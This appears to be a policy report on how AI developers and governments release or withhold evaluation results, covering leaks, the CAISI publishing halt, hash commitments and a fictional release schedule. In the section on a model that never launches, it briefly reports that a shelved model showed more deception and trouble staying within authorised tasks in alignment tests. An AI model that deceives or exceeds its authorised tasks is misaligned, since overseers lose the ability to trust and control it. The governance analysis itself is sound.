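Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools were not involved. It described the files as early drafts but confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers and considered the model "a step change".

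The draft made claims about the model's capabilities but was not a full evaluation report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, quotes its description of the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also said the model scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of cybersecurity and other skills. The quoted passages contain no scores, test methods or working exploits, so they were of little use to attackers. They did, however, give investors an alarming claim that nobody outside the company could check.

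Investors reacted the next day. By 3:15 p.m. GMT, CrowdStrike's shares had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks' 5.5%, Zscaler's 5.6%, Netskope's 6.3% and Tenable's 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026). Other news may have contributed, and the bank Berenberg said the functions under discussion were not new in principle. But according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, software and security shares dropped again after Anthropic officially described the model's skill at finding software flaws.

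Anyone who had found the draft before *Fortune* did could have bet against those companies. A marketing draft can therefore be as valuable to a trader as the system card. The people who write, design and upload it need to be on the access list and under the same trading ban as the testers.

### Why the safeguards failed

| Early release | Trigger | Safeguard that failed | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
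| BLS inflation data, May 2024 | A contractor started the process two minutes early | The time lock began too late, and the new software got round the firewall | An employee saw the files after 20 minutes | No copying to the public server before 8:30; one permitted port |
| OBR forecast, November 2025 | A web developer uploaded the file two hours before its planned release | The "private" area was open to anyone who guessed the address | A journalist told the OBR eight minutes after the first download | Publication through GOV.UK |
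| Anthropic's Mythos draft, March 2026 | Staff uploaded files without making them private | Privacy depended on someone changing a setting for each file | *Fortune* told the company | Anthropic closed public access to the file store |

BLS and Anthropic both cited human error, which is accurate but not very useful. Suppose a company uploads 100 confidential files a year, and staff forget to make a file private 1% of the time. The chance that at least one file becomes public is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training might halve the error rate, but the risk would still be about 39%. If files are private by default, forgetting to change the setting leaves a picture missing from a web page, which someone will notice and fix.

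The OBR and BLS had protections, but nobody had checked whether they worked when someone did something unexpected. Everyone at the OBR thought the draft area was private, but trying once to open a draft without logging in would have shown that it wasn't.

Outsiders are also getting better at finding such mistakes. Nolan notes that AI coding tools can write programs that scan a company's public files and recognise how it names them. A developer should assume that someone is checking the likely address of its next system card every minute.

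### A procedure for releasing a system card

A developer should keep raw transcripts, working exploits and unredacted versions out of the publishing system, in separate storage that the website cannot reach. An early release would then reveal only what the developer was about to publish anyway.

Everything in the publishing system should be private by default, including images and attachments. The OBR had 25 files to publish on Budget day, and a single chart of scores could reveal much of a system card. A file should become public only when one person deliberately releases it and another approves.

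Until release, each file's address should include a long random string. With 16 random letters and digits there are about 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities, so a program making a million guesses per second would need more than 100 billion years on average to find the address. The developer can create a short, readable address at release. Random addresses are only a backup for a proper lock, though, because they can leak without being guessed. In 2018, Apple revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch through a public list of its website's pages.

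The developer should upload the final document as late as it safely can. The OBR's file was on the public server for two hours before its planned release, which gave the automated visitor time to find it. However, staff rushing to upload a document at the last minute can make mistakes and have no time to correct them. The developer can reduce this risk by rehearsing with a dummy document of the same size and format while the real one stays on an internal system. NCSC considered a program that would automatically send the OBR's report to its website at the right time, but judged that the OBR had too few IT staff to maintain it. A large AI developer has enough IT staff to maintain such a program.

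A time lock on the public server should block every request for the file by default and allow access only from the release time onwards. BLS had blocked copying only during a particular period, so anyone who started before that period got through. The lock should depend on the server's clock, not on when an employee starts the process. Two people should check the date, hour and time zone, because even a working lock can open early if any of these is wrong.

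Unlike the jobs report, AI launches are often delayed, so the developer also needs a safe way to change the release time. The same two people should approve each change, and the system should keep the file locked if they disagree or don't respond. Networks that store copies of the file must not do so before the release. The developer should find out beforehand how to delete all the copies and who has the authority to do it. The OBR, for example, had a contract with its hosting company but not with Cloudflare.

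Before each release, someone who didn't build the system should try to break the lock with the dummy document. They should at least try to:

- Start the release two minutes early.
- Close the usual transfer route and see whether the software finds another.
- Open the file without logging in, both at its real address and at addresses guessed from earlier system cards.
- Release a file with an old timestamp, and one added by hand.
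- Delete the file and check whether copies are still available elsewhere.

Any software update can change the results of these tests, so passing them once is not enough. BLS's new software would have failed the test with the closed route, which its old software would have passed.

During the hours before release, a program outside the developer's network should request the real file every few seconds and raise an alarm if a request succeeds. With this check, the OBR could have known about the problem at 11:35 instead of 11:43. That might have been early enough to remove the file before the first Reuters alert, when it had been downloaded only 13 times. Removing the file would not have recovered the copies people already had. The alarm should go directly to a named person with the authority to withdraw or publish the document, and to a deputy, so that senior staff don't have to learn about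 the early release from social media. The developer should also prepare in advance for the separate decision of what to tell the public.

The website may also fail at the moment of release, so the developer needs a backup channel, such as a second site with a different hosting company but the same lock and tests. Beforehand, the developer should announce both sites, without giving the file's address, and decide how long to wait before switching, perhaps five minutes. Otherwise, staff will argue during the outage about whether the main site is about to recover.

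During any delay, nobody should answer individual questions about the result until the release manager sends an all-clear. The release manager should send it only after opening the public document from outside the company's network and checking that it is the right version. Until then, employees should give everyone who asks the same reply, that the document is late and will be available to everyone at once.

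The same rule has to cover reporters with early copies. Their agreement could extend the embargo until the document is public, but by no more than perhaps 15 minutes, so that the developer can't use a technical fault to delay bad news. Urgent safety warnings would still go out during a delay.

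## Keeping a hold from becoming suppression

The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps its jobs figures secret until release, but few people suspect it of hiding them, because the release date is public. The agency announces its release dates for the coming year, as OMB's Directive No. 3 requires, and officials cannot cancel a report just because the number is bad. A missing figure would also be obvious. When a government shutdown stopped the agency from collecting the data for October 2025's unemployment rate, the agency had to leave a gap in a monthly series that goes back to 1948.

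Most AI evaluation results have no release date of their own and come out when the model launches, so a cancelled launch can keep them secret permanently without anyone deciding to hide them.

### A model that never launches

In late September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

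Shelving the model was probably the right decision, and the public did learn of the judgement. But OpenAI didn't go ahead with the launch, which would have come with a system card, and California's SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model. OpenAI therefore had no deadline for explaining how often the model deceived people, or in what kind of test. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with its own system card.

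Results from a failed model may be more useful to other developers than results from a successful one, since those developers may be about to train a model in the same way. Leaving out the failures also distorts the public record. If a developer tests ten models, shelves the three that fail and publishes cards for the other seven, a reader of the cards would conclude that the developer's models always pass.

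A disclosure rule shouldn't penalize caution, though. If a developer had to publish more about a model it shelved than about one it launched, it would have a reason to launch the model anyway or test it less thoroughly. The deadline should be the same in both cases, so it should run from the date of the test, not the launch.

### The order to CAISI

A government can stop its own evaluator from publishing finished work. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry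 out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) accepted that advanced models raise serious security problems and praised the National Security Agency's expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He made the modest request that the two officials let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which left them to decide what was possible.

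Publication has partly resumed. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI updates since the halt included assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and two guidance documents, but no assessment of an American model. The Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", though that does seem to be true of research on particular American models.

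NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes the security argument harder to follow. CAISI wrote it with Britain's AISI and released it on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. It compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

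An attacker can learn from this that the best American models are good at hacking. It doesn't show which model achieved which score, but that information is more useful to customers and investors than to attackers, who can try the public models themselves. AISI already publishes such results by name. By May 2026 it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CAISI may also have classified findings that would be dangerous to release, but that would justify withholding only those findings, not every assessment.

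CAISI may also have dropped propaganda and censorship from its assessments of Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan told CAISI to test those models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the latest assessments no longer covered them, and asked whether future ones would. Concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons can't explain the omission. This kind of suppression is also harder to notice than a complete halt, because a report still comes out.

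Cairncross may soon have more control over CAISI, because the three senior staff due to move to the White House would report to him and Kratsios. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. That would be roughly two months before news of the halt.

### The framework the public can't read

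The White House has also withheld the rules for its own review. On 3 August 2026, an official confirmed that the voluntary framework required by the executive order was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, technology companies went to the White House to go through it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

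Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories warned in their letter that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon sent 132 pages, but the commentator Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the nonprofit narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for joining the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

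The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny lists the grounds for withholding each record.

| Records withheld | Pages | Government's grounds |
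|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 notices to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government has a reasonable case for withholding parts of the notices, since an attacker could use a list of the organisations testing a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. Its case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The companies under review have read it, and some of its seven pages probably deal with ordinary matters such as whom to contact or how to appeal. One privilege the government claims covers internal deliberation, but it normally protects drafts and advice, not a policy that officials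 have adopted. The government therefore probably depends on its other grounds, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on them by early November.

The draft order is also the only record the government identified about its legal authority. For now, outsiders can judge the scheme's legality only from the published order and officials' statements about it.

### A red-teaming report that never came out

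NIST had held back AI results before the 2026 dispute. In October 2024, it ran a two-day red-teaming exercise with the company Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Virginia, where around 40 researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

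NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with it told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this account rests on a few mostly anonymous sources. If it is right, officials who expected trouble could leave the report unpublished without anyone ordering them to, because no deadline obliged them to publish it or explain why they hadn't.

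### The case for secrecy

Officials can still have good reasons to keep some results secret. If a report ranks models by how well they attack one type of software, a criminal can learn from it which model to use and what to aim it at. Developers may also refuse to hand over unreleased models, or models without safeguards, if they expect the government to publish whatever it finds.

Under the executive order, publishing ordinary scores could also reveal the classified threshold. Suppose CAISI publishes scores of 51, 58, 62 and 70 for four models on a test much like the classified one, and people learn that only the last two count as covered frontier models. The threshold is then probably between 58 and 62, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could try to keep its next model's measured score at 57. It would have been sensible to pause publication for a few weeks while several agencies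 worked this out.

But the pause was reportedly meant to last while agencies carried out the order, and by August they had finished the framework and held the meeting to present it. Four months later, CAISI's list still had no assessment of an American model. The original reason may still apply to some results, but outsiders can't tell, because no official has published the reason or said when it will expire.

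### Who can block an outside evaluator's report

An outside evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, and usually signs a confidentiality agreement to get it. Developers rarely publish these agreements, so most of what is known about them comes from short statements by evaluators and companies.

METR, which tests whether models can work autonomously, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website. Three months later, OpenAI said it generally reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

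Reviews under these two descriptions could have very different results. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model "probably" crossed a threshold. A company that can check only for confidential information has no say over that word. A company that can check accuracy can argue about it, but the evaluator can refuse to change it. A company with a right of approval can hold up the whole report until the evaluator removes the word. Readers of METR's statement could see that OpenAI had the power to change a finding, though the statement doesn't show that it did. Every evaluator should include a similar statement.

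An approval clause can let a sponsor delay unfavorable results for years, as happened in medicine with the thyroid drug Synthroid. In 1987 the drug's maker hired Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper rivals, and she found them equivalent. Her contract barred publication without the company's written consent. In January 1995, after the company's new owner threatened legal action, she withdrew her paper less than two weeks before the journal *JAMA* was due to print it. *JAMA* published it in April 1997.

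Universities now commonly give a sponsor 30 to 60 days to check a paper for confidential information, but no right to block its publication. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similarly limited right for AI developers. The time limit is an important addition, because a company with even a narrow right to review a report could otherwise block it by never finishing its review.

Even a good contract can't stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time. The developer could weaken the threat of replacement by committing in advance to one evaluator for several models, or by letting a safety institute choose the evaluator.

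Government evaluators have a similar problem, since CAISI's original agreements did not provide for public transparency. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the Commerce Department's page about its new agreements was gone six days after the department announced them in May 2026. A testing agreement should specify who decides on publication, and the parties should publish that clause.

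### Limits on delay

The simplest remedy is to set a publication deadline for every evaluation. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar limit would suit the judgement, the overall scores and a general account of the method. Working exploits and weapons information would still need separate, longer holds.

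A 90-day limit would not be hard to meet. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, so its summary would have been due by 24 January 2027, and it published on 2 December. The limit would have made a difference for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose results would have been due by late December even if OpenAI never released the model. The 90 days should start when the evaluator first gets access, since a developer could otherwise avoid the deadline by calling the results preliminary indefinitely.

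A deadline in a company's policy or an agency's handbook is weaker than one in law because the people who set it can break it. The White House could have overruled a CAISI deadline in June as easily as it stopped CAISI's reports. But the missed date would have been public, and reporters would not have needed unnamed sources to find out about the halt.

Some delays are justified, so anyone who misses the deadline should publish written reasons. To refuse the request in the records suit, the government had to list each document with its date, length and grounds for withholding. The public learned from that list that the framework has seven pages and that officials sent 28 notices about trusted partners. But the list also shows how easily reasons become boilerplate, since "national security" could justify withholding almost anything. A useful statement would name the part of the result it covers,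 the harm that publication would cause, the official responsible and the date on which the reason expires. An official who wants more time should have to write a new statement.

The public should still get a minimum summary during a justified delay. Senators took this approach in an August 2026 letter about the government's policy on AI models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, so officials couldn't use one secret detail to avoid answering at all. For an evaluation, the summary should state who ran the test and when, which type of harm it covered, whether the safeguards were on, whether the model crossed the developer's threshold, and what kind of information is being withheld. A code number can replace the name of an unannounced model.

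A summary this short can mislead, as "12 out of 12" could have for the Zero Energy test, so the evaluator, rather than the developer's press office, should write it. The summary would also have to leave out the judgement where that judgement is classified, as it may be for a covered frontier model.

An independent reviewer should then check whether the secrecy is necessary. The reviewer would need a security clearance, access to the full result and the right to say publicly that a hold is unjustified, without revealing the withheld information. The need is clearest for nuclear results, because even Anthropic gets only a high-level account of them. A judge can already read withheld records privately in a freedom of information case, but that review comes late. Protect Democracy waited 84 days just for the government's refusal, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during that time.

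The reviewer also needs protection from dismissal. CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who are supposed to be independent watchdogs, in January 2025. A fixed term set by law would help, and so would reporting to both Congress and the White House. For a private developer, a safety institute could appoint the reviewer and the developer would pay the fee. In either case, the access list grows by one person, which is a small risk compared with that of an unjustified hold that lasts for years.

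### Whistleblowers and confidentiality terms

All of these remedies assume that someone outside knows the result exists. If a developer hides a test completely, only the people who ran it can reveal it, and they may have signed agreements to stay silent. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that had threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

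California's SB 53 now protects some of these people, namely employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response.

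The law protects the developer's own employees, but not a METR or SecureBio tester who finds the same danger. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A model that has become dangerously good at biology may not violate any law, so the act may not protect a tester who reports it.

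Evaluators can close much of this gap in their contracts. The agreement should state that nothing in it prevents the evaluator or its staff from warning a named safety institute or regulator, in confidence, about a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. It should name at least two recipients, in case one is suppressing the result. Recipients of classified findings would have to be people with clearance, such as an inspector general or the staff of a congressional intelligence committee.

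A good channel would also make leaks less tempting. The public learned of the order to CAISI because people spoke anonymously to a newspaper. That did no obvious harm, since they revealed a decision and no test results, but the next person might hand over transcripts to prove their point. A confidential channel would let that person show the evidence to an official who can act on it, instead of giving a working exploit to reporters who have no safe place to store it.

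### Using a hash to expose later changes

A result can also come out on time but with its conclusion softened. A results freeze is meant to prevent this. After the freeze, anyone who wants to change a result has to log the change as a correction. But a company that controls both the result and the log could alter them, and readers would see only the final version.

A cryptographic hash makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work out the contents of an unpredictable file from its hash.

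At the freeze, the evaluator calculates the hash of the final file and publishes it somewhere the developer can't edit, such as a public log run by someone else. The result stays secret. When the developer releases the file weeks later, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If an executive has changed "crossed the threshold" to "approached the threshold", the hashes won't match. An honest correction gets its own file and hash, with a note explaining the change, so readers can see both versions. Everyone has to keep the exact file, because saving it in a different format would also change the hash.

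A short result needs extra protection. Suppose the frozen file contains only the sentence "The model took full control in N of 41 tasks." N can be any whole number from 0 to 41, so there are only 42 possible files. A trader who guesses the wording can hash all 42 on a laptop in well under a second and learn the score by seeing which one matches the published hash. Even a long report is vulnerable if the trader gets a draft missing only the final score.

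The solution is to add a salt, a long random string that the evaluator keeps secret until publication. If *r* is the salt, *m* is the result and ‖ means joining them end to end, the evaluator publishes:

commitment = hash(*r* ‖ *m*)

The trader now has to guess the salt as well as the score. A salt of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so finding the right one at a trillion guesses per second would take more than a billion billion years on average. The evaluator reveals the salt along with the result so that readers can check the match. The salt should have a fixed length so that nobody can dispute where it ends and the result begins. The evaluator should also keep a backup of the salt, because nobody can check the match without it.

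Each part of a result can have its own salt and commitment. The developer could then publish the judgement and scores on time while keeping the transcripts sealed. A cleared auditor could later check that the transcripts matched those in the file at the freeze.

A matching hash shows only that the file existed by the time the commitment became public and hasn't changed since. The result could still be false, because a score that a tester invented, or one from a test too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, will also have a valid hash. The hash can't reveal pressure applied before the commitment either, so the freeze should happen before the executives who will decide on the launch see the result.

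A published commitment also doesn't prove that the result is complete. A developer could run five tests, publish five commitments and open only the most flattering. It could also commit to two reports with opposite conclusions and later reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, evaluators should register each test in the public log before it starts, allow one original commitment per test, and open every commitment by the latest publication date. Anyone could then count the commitments that remained unopened.

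The log would reveal that someone was testing an unannounced model, and that information is worth money to people who bet on launch dates. A safety institute could avoid this by combining all its commitments into a single weekly hash and publishing one even in weeks with no tests. A developer could still run a test without registering it, and the hashes would not show it. An auditor might notice the computing time the test used, or one of the testers might report it.

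## A worked schedule from first result to publication, with responses to a leak

Suppose a developer called Fellside plans to launch its next model, Fellside 3, on Thursday 17 June 2027. Its testers start work on 27 April. On 3 May, 45 days before the launch, they find that the model took full control of a simulated company network in 11 of 20 attempts, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Fellside's safety policy sets the danger threshold at 5 of 20. Fellside is fictional, and the dates and numbers are illustrative.

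### The schedule

Before testing began, Fellside registered the test in a public log under a code number. The entry gave a latest publication date of 26 July, 90 days after the testers got access. Willis (2025) announced a trial of a similar practice at Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the software's maker, Project Zero says publicly that it has done so.

| Date | Step | Owner | Readers | Permitted content | Check |
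|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May (day −45) | First result and access list | Testing lead | 12 named employees | Judgement and scores; only four testers can open transcripts | A records officer outside the testing team logs the judgement, the list and the time |
| 18 May (day −30) | Government notice and testing | Policy lead | 20 officials at CAISI, the lead recipient, and AISI | The model, judgement, overall scores and method; CAISI can examine transcripts at Fellside's offices | Signed receipts; a log of each use of the model |
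| 7 June (day −10) | Results freeze and hash | Testing lead | Reviewers, then the chief executive | Final judgement, scores and method | The hash is in the public log before the chief executive reads the file |
| 14 June (day −3) | Outside evaluators' final texts | Each evaluator | Release manager and two editors | The evaluators' findings, without hazardous detail | A hash of each text; a record of every cut Fellside requested |
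| 16 June (day −1) | Briefing of officials who must act | Policy lead | Six officials | The judgement and the action needed, in a spoken briefing | A list of job titles, reasons and times, ready to publish |
| 17 June (day 0) | Simultaneous publication | Release manager | Everyone | System card, frozen result file, evaluators' reports, list of early readers | Someone outside Fellside's network opens the files and checks the hash |
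| 15 September (day +90) | Review of withheld technical detail | Independent reviewer | The reviewer and testers, then the public | Whatever is no longer dangerous | A public notice of what came out, what stays secret and the next review date |

The testing lead logs the first judgement before telling any executive. This is because the chief executive will probably guess the result once officials have the model, and could pressure the reviewers in the weeks before the freeze.

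Fellside waits 15 days before notifying officials so that its testers can repeat the test and rule out a setup error. It might have less time if it also planned to give trusted partners early access. If partners were due to get Fellside 3 on 3 June, the full 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 would have to start on 4 May, the day after the first result.

The government should keep its own access log. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished US framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs, and limits employees' access to a model during the review.

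Two outside evaluators, with four staff each, also test the model from 18 May. By the day before the launch, 50 people know the judgement, up from 12 on 3 May. At the illustrative 0.1% chance per person, the risk of a leak rises from 1.2% to 4.9%. None of the 50 is a reporter, because news that a model has crossed a threshold could move share prices. The dates in the table are the latest that Fellside should allow. If its reviewers confirm the judgement in May, the company can publish it that month.

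### Deadlines for software flaws

The September review covers details such as the techniques that drew out the model's hacking ability. It comes too late for any real software flaw the model found during testing, because security researchers now publish flaws much sooner.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish nearly every flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the maker had not fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. If Fellside reported a flaw on 3 May 2027, Project Zero's limit would expire on 2 July, and Anthropic's would expire on 2 June for a serious flaw or 17 June for any other.

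| Limit | Publication date | Compared with the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (both organisations in 2026) | 1 August | 45 days after |
| 60 days (Project Zero from February 2027) | 2 July | 15 days after |
| 45 days (Anthropic, less serious flaws) | 17 June | Same day |
| 30 days (Anthropic, serious flaws) | 2 June | 15 days before |

Both organisations shortened their limits because AI has made it much more likely that someone else, perhaps an attacker, will find the same flaw. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately from the patch that fixes it, so there is little point in withholding the details after a patch. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

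Short limits have drawbacks. Software makers told Project Zero that some of them might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet, which is partly why Project Zero is shortening the limit in stages. Many flaws also stay unfixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%, although some of the reports may have been recent.

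Fellside therefore can't count on keeping a flaw secret until launch. Its report to the maker should describe the flaw without mentioning Fellside 3 or its score. Fellside can still disclose that an AI model found the flaw, as Anthropic promises to do in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

### Who decides when the schedule breaks down

Fellside should settle in advance who takes charge in an emergency, and name a deputy for each person.

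| Event | Who decides | Time limits | Published | Withheld | Records to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finding too severe to wait | Head of security | 1 hour to confirm it; 4 hours to warn the software's maker; 24 hours to warn the government's cyber-defence agency; 7 days to warn the public if attacks continue | The product at risk and how to protect it | The exploit, the model's name and its score | The transcript; who received the warning and when |
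| A leaked headline | Release manager, with the testing lead | 5 minutes to alert them; 1 hour to check the facts; 4 hours to publish | Judgement, overall score, test conditions, date of the full system card | Sensitive methods and transcripts | Access list, drafts, email and website logs |
| Leaked hazardous detail | Head of security, with CAISI | 1 hour to request removal; 4 hours to warn the maker; 24 hours to publish advice | Protective steps, and the judgement if the leak reveals it | The leaked material and any link to it | Transcript access logs, downloads, marked copies |
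| Suspicious bets or trades | General counsel | 1 hour to preserve logs; 24 hours to compare times; 72 hours to refer the case | Usually nothing | The result and the launch date | Access times, trade times, staff trading declarations |

The five-minute limit comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' crisis plan, which gives staff that long to alert senior officials, though the Department of Labor OIG found that they took much longer in 2024. The 24-hour and 72-hour limits follow the EU's rules for products that contain software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. The seven-day limit is Anthropic's. The one-hour and four-hour limits are guesses at what a prepared team could manage.

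The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the EU rules, a customer complaint or even a media report can start the clock. Fellside's clock should likewise start when any employee learns of the problem. If it started only when an executive learned of it, the company would gain time by being slow to tell its executives.

### A finding too severe to wait

On 10 May, Fellside 3 breaks into the test network through an unknown flaw in remote-access software that many hospitals use. An engineer recognises the technique from reports of recent hospital break-ins, so criminals may already have it.

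The engineer phones the head of security, who can send a warning without asking the chief executive. The maker gets a full description of the attack. The cyber-defence agency gets the protective steps, such as switching off one feature, and passes them to hospitals. None of them needs to know how the model scored. OpenAI already has a procedure for reporting flaws that its AI tools find in other companies' software, set out in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

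A public warning on the first day could do harm, because criminals who hadn't found the flaw would learn where to look. The EU rules allow for this risk by letting a national response team that receives a report delay sharing it in exceptional cases on security grounds, though it normally tells its counterparts in other affected countries straight away. If attacks are still going on after seven days, secrecy is probably helping the attackers more than the hospitals, so Fellside publishes the protective steps even if there is no patch. Under Anthropic's policy, a maker that is actively working on a fix can ask for another seven days, and Fellside could allow the same.

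Confidentiality agreements can hinder a warning. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find software flaws. It originally required them to keep their findings inside the programme, but in May 2026 it changed the terms so that they could tell regulators, software maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had been pressing for this in private. Fellside's contracts should allow urgent warnings from the start.

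Sometimes there is no particular flaw to fix. If Fellside 3 has become much better at hacking in general, every organisation with a computer network has reason to prepare, so Fellside should publish the judgement early instead of privately warning a few favoured companies. Anthropic faced this situation with Mythos. According to Axios, Anthropic researcher Logan Graham said the security industry needed to know because other companies might release similar models within 6 to 18 months.

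### A leaked headline

At 6 p.m. in New York on Friday 28 May, a reporter asks Fellside to confirm that its next model has crossed a hacking threshold. By then 40 people know the judgement, and Fellside can't tell how many others the leaker has told.

By 10 p.m., Fellside posts a short statement that the model crossed the threshold in preliminary tests, taking control of a simulated network in 11 of 20 attempts, with its safeguards off and no defenders. Fellside also promises the full system card by 17 June. Because the results freeze is still ten days away, Fellside hashes the current draft that night, and any later change counts as a correction.

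Publishing to everyone at once removes the advantage of hearing the headline early, and the headline alone helps an attacker very little.

US securities law is based on similar reasoning. Under Regulation FD, a company that accidentally gives important information to only some investors must publish it within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. Deloitte's *Part 243 — Regulation FD* reproduces the rule. The rule might not apply to a leak like Fellside's, because an employee who discloses information in breach of a duty doesn't count as acting for the company.

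The rule's deadline would also be too late. Monday 31 May is a US holiday, so Fellside would have until Tuesday morning, while people could bet on prediction markets all weekend. The exchange allows an exception for speed. It normally makes companies wait up to five minutes after the close of trading to release important news, but Davis Polk's *NYSE Requires Listed Companies to Delay Issuing Material News* notes that a company correcting an accidental disclosure doesn't have to.

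Anthropic responded the same day its Mythos draft was exposed, but the statement Nolan quotes included no scores or test conditions, so investors had little basis for judging the draft's claims.

Fellside should also respond to a false headline by publishing the real judgement within four hours. If it denied false stories but refused to comment on true ones, reporters would soon treat a refusal as confirmation.

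### Leaked hazardous detail

Now suppose that someone posts a transcript containing a working exploit for the hospital software, and 40 strangers download it before the website removes it. Publishing a leaked headline to everyone reduces the leaker's advantage, but publishing the exploit would make matters worse because each new reader may be another attacker.

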